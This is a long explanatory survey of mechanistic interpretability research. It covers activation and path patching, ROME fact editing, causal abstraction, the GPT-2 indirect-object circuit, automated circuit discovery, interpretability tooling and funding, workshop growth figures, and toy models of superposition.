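Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results may differ. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", restoring one in the corrupted run fully recovers the answer, but corrupting one in the clean run has no effect because the other still produces it.

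Activation patching has several names because different groups arrived at it separately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis".

### Two papers from April 2020

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. A drug may cure an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the illness too. The aspirin is then a mediator, and the analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through it from the rest. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias.

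In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has for "man", a method called activation patching. To find the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run the same model on both sentences, unlike doctors, who can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

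On a set of sentences about pairs of occupations, patching the attention of ten heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all 144. The other heads may still have affected the output, since patching many of them had the opposite effect.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) investigated whether BERT followed a two-step algorithm that solves inference problems involving negation. The algorithm finds which of two words is more general, then reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

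If BERT stores the result of the first step at some location, copying the vector there from one problem into another should flip the answer exactly when the two results differ. Geiger and colleagues tried this for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps at one location. BERT matched the algorithm perfectly within several subsets, the largest with 98 examples. Random effects would almost never produce a subset of even 20 examples, so the match was real, but it covered only a small part of the data. Probes could read the first step's result at 34 of the 36 locations tested, so they did little to show where BERT used it.

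### ROME and the location of facts

Patching reached a wider audience through ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) credited Vig and colleagues with patching. Meng's team ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time.

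Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention.

Meng and colleagues then treated an MLP layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To make the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" return a new value $v_*$, which leads the model to answer "Paris", they computed

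$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the choice of $C$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. If $C$ is the identity matrix, any key at right angles to $k_*$ still returns its old value.

ROME's edit succeeded for 99.8% of facts on one benchmark, but fine-tuning a single layer succeeded for 99.6%. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best. ROME is therefore stronger evidence that editing these layers can change facts than that the model stores facts only there.

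### When an algorithm describes a network

Geiger and colleagues admitted in 2020 that their test had no formal grounding. Causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern had defined for causal models in 2019, provided that grounding. Under this definition, an algorithm faithfully describes a network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part. *Parasite Features* (2026) states the strictest version, in which each matching part is a set of neurons and the outputs must agree for every pair of inputs.

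In practice researchers measure how often the outputs agree. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the example of carrying the one. To add 17 and 25, the algorithm sets a carry variable to 1 and returns 42. In 30 + 47 the carry is 0, and inserting that 0 into the first sum gives 32. If some features of a language model represent the carry, copying them from the second problem into the first should also make the model answer 32. The share of cases that agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

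$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\,H_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)\,\right]$$

Here $H$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, $X$ the variable and $\Pi$ the matching features. Each pair in $D$ consists of a base input $b$ and a source input $c$.

The usual search method, distributed alignment search, rotates a layer's activations and trains the rotation until a few of the new directions behave like the variable. For the carry in addition, the best layer reached only 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. Either the schoolbook method describes these models poorly, or the search missed the right features. On multiple-choice science questions, a variable for the position of the right option reached 84% in Llama.

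A rotation is a linear map, but the definition does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if non-linear maps are allowed, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task, under assumptions that large networks roughly meet. The most important assumption is that each layer keeps all the information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the layer, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and produce an internal state that makes the network give that answer.

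The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, which could be an extreme case of overfitting, but the experiments scored the maps on examples held out of training. They used Pythia models and sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model had finished training.

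Researchers had earlier raised the same concern about probes, and Tiago Pimentel, who published on it in 2020, co-wrote the paper. A high score is still informative if the map is simple and the same kind of map fails on a random network, so researchers should report both.

### A circuit for one name

The best-known circuit found by patching is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, and scores it 3.56 higher than the wrong name on average.

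They worked backwards from the output with "path patching", which changes what one head sends directly to another part of the model and leaves its other connections alone. This led them to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
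| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and also pass on the position |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Last word | Copy "Mary" if the regular name movers are missing |

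Unexpectedly, the model uses the induction heads' output here as a pointer to a position rather than to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the score difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the model had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

"Interpretability in the Wild" sets three tests for the circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average score difference for the whole model and $F(C)$ the difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally. To measure $F(C)$, the paper replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

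**Faithfulness** requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ to score similarly when the experimenter removes the same heads $K$ from both, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small. This test catches duplicate circuits that a researcher has missed. If a model has two identical circuits and the researcher finds only one, removing that one leaves nothing in the proposed circuit, but the model can still use the other. The 26-head circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect.

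**Minimality** requires every head to affect the circuit's performance, at least after some others are removed. Removing each head changed the score difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a lenient threshold.

A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. The smaller circuit would have been the better explanation by faithfulness alone, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

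Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. GPT-2 small finds the subject by detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the other name should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift raised the rate at which the model favoured the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. Their account leaves out the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task without them.

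### Automating the search

Finding such a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which parts of the model to treat as units, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

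ACDC starts at the output and works back through the connections, or edges, between heads and MLP layers. It replaces what each edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the circuit's predictions move from the full model's. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $D$ a measure of the distance between their predictions, ACDC removes an edge when

$$D(G \,\|\, H_{\text{without the edge}}) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

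Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current distance is 0.10. If cutting an edge raises the distance to 0.12, the edge is removed, because the increase of 0.02 is below the threshold. If cutting the next edge then raises the distance to 0.25, that edge is kept, because the increase of 0.13 is above the threshold.

ACDC did best on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well on the circuit for Mary and John, where it found the negative heads only at very small thresholds. Its results also depended heavily on the threshold and the measure of success. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that methods like ACDC don't show what each part of a circuit does.

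ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the result $L$ changes with each activation $e$:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, so if an activation would fall from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect is −1.2. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges, using only two forward runs and one backward run. Overall, it recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, which is surprising because the estimates were poor. On one task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically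 about double the true size. However, the method only has to rank the edges, and the reference circuits were identified by people and may contain mistakes. Syed and colleagues recommended running attribution patching first and then ACDC.

The gradient misses an input's effect when the result has levelled off, as in the saliency-map example of a score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts. From (1, 1) to (0, 0), the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by each input's change of −1 gives −0.5 per input, which together account for the whole drop of 1.

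### Which method finds the best circuits?

Until 2025 most papers tested their methods on their own choice of tasks and measures. Mueller and colleagues fixed four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic, and four open-weight models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

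where $m$ is a score difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part patched out. This is the recovery fraction again, applied to a whole circuit. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$ against size and rewards circuits that do the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1 and rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so lower is better.

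These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

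EAP-IG with steps between inputs had the best average on both scores. Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, the version of EAP-IG with steps between activations was the most accurate, so the method with the best average scores is not necessarily the best at finding the true mechanism.

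CMD also gives very little weight to small circuits, because sizes below 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the scale. A method would still score below 0.04 if its circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything at 5% and above.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered circuit methods. One averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with steps between inputs. (CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer.) Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and did especially well on CMD. No method was best on both CPR and CMD. In a separate track, flexible non-linear maps beat distributed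 alignment search, but Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, warned that such maps can find variables the model doesn't have.

By 2026, researchers were routinely using EAP-IG. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to four open-weight models of up to 4 billion parameters and chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. Two other 2026 papers cast doubt on how much such a threshold guarantees.

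*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits for the name task in GPT-2 still work when the wording changes. A circuit that attribution patching found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A negative value means that the circuit does worse than the fully patched model. Because 0.07 is already close to failure, this result is better evidence that the circuit was poor than that it failed to generalise. The circuits contained 5% of the edges, and at that size a good CMD score is only weak evidence that a circuit is faithful.

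*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found from different random samples. The worse circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness, so a researcher could reject the better circuit because of its score. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit had suggested this problem in 2022.

### Who did the work, and with what

| Work | Where the authors worked | Largest model studied |
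|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Harvard, Technion, Tel Aviv University, Palo Alto Research Center | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) |
| Geiger and colleagues | Stanford, Allen Institute for AI | BERT |
| Meng and colleagues | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | GPT-2 XL in the main experiments |
| Wang and colleagues | Redwood Research; one author also at Berkeley | GPT-2 small (117 million), with a first look at GPT-2 medium |
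| Conmy and colleagues | University College London, Cambridge, FAR AI, independent; partly at Redwood | GPT-2 small |
| Syed and colleagues | University of Maryland, independent | GPT-2 small |
| Mueller and colleagues | Boston University, Technion, Northeastern and other universities and institutes | Llama-3.1 8B |
| Sutter and colleagues | ETH Zürich, EPFL | Pythia (410 million) |

None of these groups was a lab team, but outsiders tend to associate circuits with Anthropic, and so do language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit for Mary and John in detail and credits it to Anthropic. The answer also shows that a model may remember this circuit, which now makes it a weak test for AI agents that search for circuits.

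The models were free to download, and most were small enough for a university's hardware, but compute was still a constraint. Conmy and colleagues thanked three organisations for providing it, and Syed and colleagues left exact patching out of their GPT-2 small comparisons because it needed too much. Limited compute gave these researchers a strong reason to develop faster approximations, which later made 8-billion-parameter models practical to study. Public grants paid for some of the work. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the competition entry that combined several methods, had European and German funding.

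Circuits found in small models may not carry over to larger ones. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, about three times the size of GPT-2 small, they again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

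## Open tools and the measured growth of the field

Activation patching requires software that can interrupt a model partway through its calculation, save some numbers and write others in their place. Anthropic's researchers had an internal tool for this, Garcon. When Nanda left Anthropic and tried independent research, he found plenty of good free software for using or training language models, but very little for studying their internals. So he built TransformerLens in 2022, taking much of its design from Garcon.

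### Reading and changing activations

TransformerLens works through hooks. A hook is a function attached to a chosen point in the model. When the calculation reaches that point, the function receives the activation there and can either record it or return a changed version, which the model then uses. This code patches GPT-2 small on the two prompts about Mary and John:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

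model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
clean     = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
place = "blocks.9.hook_in"

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

def patch(value, hook):
    value[:, -1] = cache[place][:, -1]
    return value

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])
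```

`run_with_cache` runs the clean prompt and saves every activation. The function `patch` takes the residual stream entering layer 9 and replaces the vector at the last word (position −1) with the saved one. The final line runs the corrupted prompt with this hook in place. If the model now gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the information that distinguishes the prompts had already reached the last word by layer 9. Writing zeros instead of the saved vector would make this an ablation experiment. A researcher who only wants to train a probe can stop after saving the activations.

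The hook's name, `blocks.9.hook_in`, is as important as the hook itself. Developers organise the code of their models differently, so an experiment written for one model may not run on another. TransformerLens gives the same name to the same place in every model it supports, so a researcher can test whether a finding holds in another model by changing one line of code. Conmy and colleagues used the library to build ACDC, and Connor Kissane, an independent researcher, used it to replicate part of Anthropic's work on the induction bump.

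For several years this uniformity took a lot of work to maintain. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the maintainers had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library's own transformer. Any difference from the original could introduce a bug, and requests for new models piled up. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the main public source of open-weight models, and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. At release it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0.

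The new version also leaves a model's weights unchanged. Earlier versions rearranged them by default to make them easier to analyse, so anyone repeating an old experiment must turn on a compatibility mode to get the same activations.

Jonah Larson, a software engineer, became the main maintainer in February 2026 when Bryce Meyer stepped back. The project's credits list no funder. Keeping up with new models is still most of the work, so Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft the adapters.

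### Borrowing a very large model

Nanda argued that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. That was true of much early work, but it also kept researchers on small models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better ones were available to download.

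Hardware explains part of this, because just running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. But small models are also quicker to experiment on and have earlier results to build on, so the survey can't show how many researchers wanted a larger model but could not run one.

The group's answer was to send the experiment to the model. NNsight is a free library that extends PyTorch, the software in which researchers write most neural networks. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a service that keeps large models loaded on shared hardware. An experiment has four steps:

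1. The researcher writes the intervention in ordinary PyTorch code. NNsight records the operations as a graph without executing them.
2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points.
4. The researcher gets back only the values marked for saving.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrated NNsight by giving Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and setting three neurons to 10 at the last word, which made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines in NNsight and six with ordinary PyTorch hooks. The larger benefit is that adding `remote=True` runs the same three lines on NDIF's hardware, where several people can experiment on one loaded copy of a model at the same time.

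The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million for the project, with David Bau as principal investigator. In 2026 the service is open and free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It runs on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois and accepts researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. People anywhere can use NNsight on their own machines, and the Workbench web app requires no programming.

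NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists language models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024. Users can also request other models, including copies saved during training. NDIF therefore solves much of the hardware problem for open-weight models, but the weights of closed models remain secret.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. SAELens is a library for training and using them. TransformerLens removed its own SAE code in version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes SAELens as a library of Decode, which also runs Neuronpedia. David Chanin develops SAELens, which had reached version 6 by January 2026.

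An SAE can have a million latents, and somebody has to find out what each one responds to. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a latent, see the texts that activate it most and read a suggested label. Users can also turn latents up or down and see how the model's answers change.

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 small and data from OpenAI. At first it was a game in which players explained neurons. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, and Lin closed it in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers.

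When Neuronpedia made an early request for funding, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin was doing all the programming and spending $3,000–5,000 a month on servers and databases. Even GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was hard to afford because it needed a GPU. Lin later thanked the Long Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AISTOF and OpenAI's Superalignment team for important contributions to the project. Decode also takes public donations.

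When Johnny Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025, the site covered 11 models and more than 60 million latents and similar items. Its collaborators now include teams inside AI labs as well as outside researchers, and it hosts the interactive version of Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools.

In August 2026 Lin released interp-engine, the software that runs the site. It offers 34 standard places to read or change activations across model designs. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that it was about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's own library on one task with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in those tools. Such errors matter because a bug in a widely used library can put the same mistake into many papers, and replications that use the library will repeat it.

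### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

A library can save a researcher months of programming, but the researcher still has to pay for training SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave away trained SAEs and wrote that the cost of training a full set was limiting research outside industry.

Their figures show why. To train an SAE, they first ran Gemma 2 on billions of tokens and saved the activations. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token, and each takes four bytes. For 8 billion tokens this comes to

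$$3{,}584 \times 4 \times 8 \times 10^9 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer. The team trained SAEs at three places in each of 42 layers, and did the same for the 26 layers of a smaller model. Storing all this was still cheaper than running the model again for every new SAE. Altogether, the project used more than 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3.

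*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three of 46 in 27B | All |
| SAEs | Over 400, or over 2,000 with variants that differ in sparsity | About 4,500 in the set that covers every layer, variants included |
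| Chat versions of the models | Three layers of 9B | Every model |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over a trillion |

The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers in total, and the release includes an SAE for every combination of three places in each layer, two widths and two levels of sparsity. This makes 2,256 SAEs, and the chat versions double the number to roughly 4,500. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, and some dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab to date, as far as the team knows.

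By then the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but it hoped that others would find the release useful. McDougall and colleagues listed open problems for them to work on, such as how Gemma 3 4B does addition and whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

These releases gave outsiders tools that few could have made themselves. They also steer research towards Gemma, because anyone who wants to study another model or train the SAEs differently has to repeat the expensive training.

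Several of the people who made these tools came from outside the large companies. Tom Lieberum had looked for induction heads in public models as a master's student, and Arthur Conmy had led the work on ACDC before joining Google DeepMind. Callum McDougall, who led the second release, had written the best-known course in the field.

### How newcomers learned the methods

In the interpretability chapter of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, students build GPT-2 from scratch, look for induction heads with TransformerLens and then reproduce the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects. The exercises come with solutions and code to copy. Students who finish them have repeated, in simplified form, much of the work that Anthropic and Redwood Research published in 2021 and 2022.

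Newcomers also needed problems to work on, and Nanda published a list of them, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The TransformerLens documentation directs readers to it with the encouragement that the usual reason a problem is still unsolved "is just that there aren't enough people". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* later served a similar purpose for established researchers.

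Mentoring was harder to expand than courses and lists. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones for ten weeks in Berkeley. In summer 2024 it took about 90 scholars and 40 mentors across all its subjects, including AI policy, so only some of them worked on interpretability. One of that summer's scholars co-founded Decode Research. Others wrote papers on SAEs with Nanda, so the programme gave people a way to work with lab teams without joining them.

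### Measuring the growth

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop provides the best series of numbers because it has run three times. Its program chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), published the counts in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Share with a single author | 9% | – | 24% |
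| Share whose first author led more than one submission | 6% | – | 19% |

Submissions to the workshop grew 5.6-fold in two years, and more than doubled in the seven months between the last two events. But machine learning conferences were also growing fast. Submissions to ICML's main conference grew about 2.5-fold, from roughly 9,500 in 2024 to 23,918 in 2026. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives the 2026 figure. At ICML's growth rate, the workshop would have received about 360 papers in 2026. It received more than twice as many, so interpretability gained ground within machine learning.

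Part of the increase came from AI tools that make papers quick to produce. The program chairs read hundreds of abstracts and often could not tell what a paper was claiming, even after three attempts. They ran every submission through Pangram, which detects AI-written text, and found that the share of such text had risen and was above average in single-author papers. Pangram analyzes only the style of the writing, so its scores don't show whether AI or people did the research.

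A rough way to correct for AI-written papers is to exclude all single-author papers, including the good ones. That leaves about 130 papers in 2024 and 610 in 2026, still a 4.7-fold increase. AI-written papers with several authors remain in the count, but ICML's total presumably includes some of those too. AI writing is therefore unlikely to account for all of the workshop's faster growth.

The count also includes work that was not new. The workshop has no formal proceedings, and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited papers that ICML had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing. Some of the 801 would have existed without the workshop, and others may be relabelled work.

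Acceptances are a poor measure of growth because the venue had room for only about 200 posters. In 2026 the organisers accepted additional papers as virtual posters to avoid rejecting sound work for lack of space. Quality is easier to judge from the papers they chose as spotlights. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged less than a quarter of the text in over 90% of these. The reviews are a less reliable guide to quality than they used to be, since Pangram flagged 17% of them in full.

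Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the NeurIPS 2025 workshop attracted over 600 people. They were proposing the next edition, so they had an incentive to mention a large crowd. The figure is compatible with Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred researchers, because anyone curious at the conference can attend a workshop, including people who don't do this research.

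ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150, and accepted 44, including this one, according to Neu and Paquette (2026) in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. Neu and Paquette sometimes chose new organisers over returning ones, so a third edition was not guaranteed. Its acceptance is modest evidence that the conference regards the subject as an established part of machine learning.

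Funding has grown even faster than attendance, but it is more concentrated. Goodfire alone raised $150 million in February 2026, almost 17 times NSF's grant for NDIF. This shows that investors expect interpretability to become a business, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers there are or how good their results are.

Private money pays for engineering that public projects struggle to match. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified a fast inference server so that it could collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run. The model is about two and a half times the size of the largest language model on NDIF's list.

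## Neurons with several meanings and the superposition hypothesis

Software can now record the activations of a trillion-parameter model, but the recordings are useful only if researchers can work out what each number represents. This would be easiest if every neuron represented one thing, but in 2020 Olah and colleagues described an apparent counterexample, a neuron in InceptionV1 that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

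Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several things that look unrelated. Anyone can observe polysemanticity by looking at the images that excite the neuron. Superposition is one possible explanation for it, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against confusing the two.

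A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations $a$ and $b$, and represents two features. The first feature makes the neurons fire at 2 and 1, and the second makes them fire at 1 and 2. Each neuron responds to both features, but the layer has no more features than neurons. The next layer can recover both exactly by computing $(2a-b)/3$ and $(2b-a)/3$.

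Sometimes part of a model looks polysemantic only because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical part that tracks entropy, a physicist's measure of disorder. It would become more active when a system warms up and also when two separate gases mix, and someone who had never heard of entropy would think the two events were unrelated.

### Two features in one number

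Researchers could not check directly whether InceptionV1 stored extra features in shared neurons, because they had no complete list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a group from Anthropic and Harvard, avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

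$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and $b$ is a list of constants, or biases, that the network also learns. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The simplest case has two equally important features and only one number to store them in. If their weights are 1 and −1 and the biases are zero, then $h = x_1 - x_2$:

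- If the features are 0.8 and 0, then $h$ is 0.8 and the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If they are 0 and 0.6, then $h$ is −0.6 and the network returns 0 and 0.6, which is also right.
- If they are 0.8 and 0.6, then $h$ is 0.2. The network returns 0.2 and 0, a squared error of 0.72.

The error in the last case is called interference. Without the ReLU, interference would occur even when only one feature was present, since the output for the first input would be 0.8 and −0.8.

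The network could instead store one feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the other. If each feature is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, independently of the other, the expected losses are

$$\text{sharing: } \frac{p^2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{storing one: } \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

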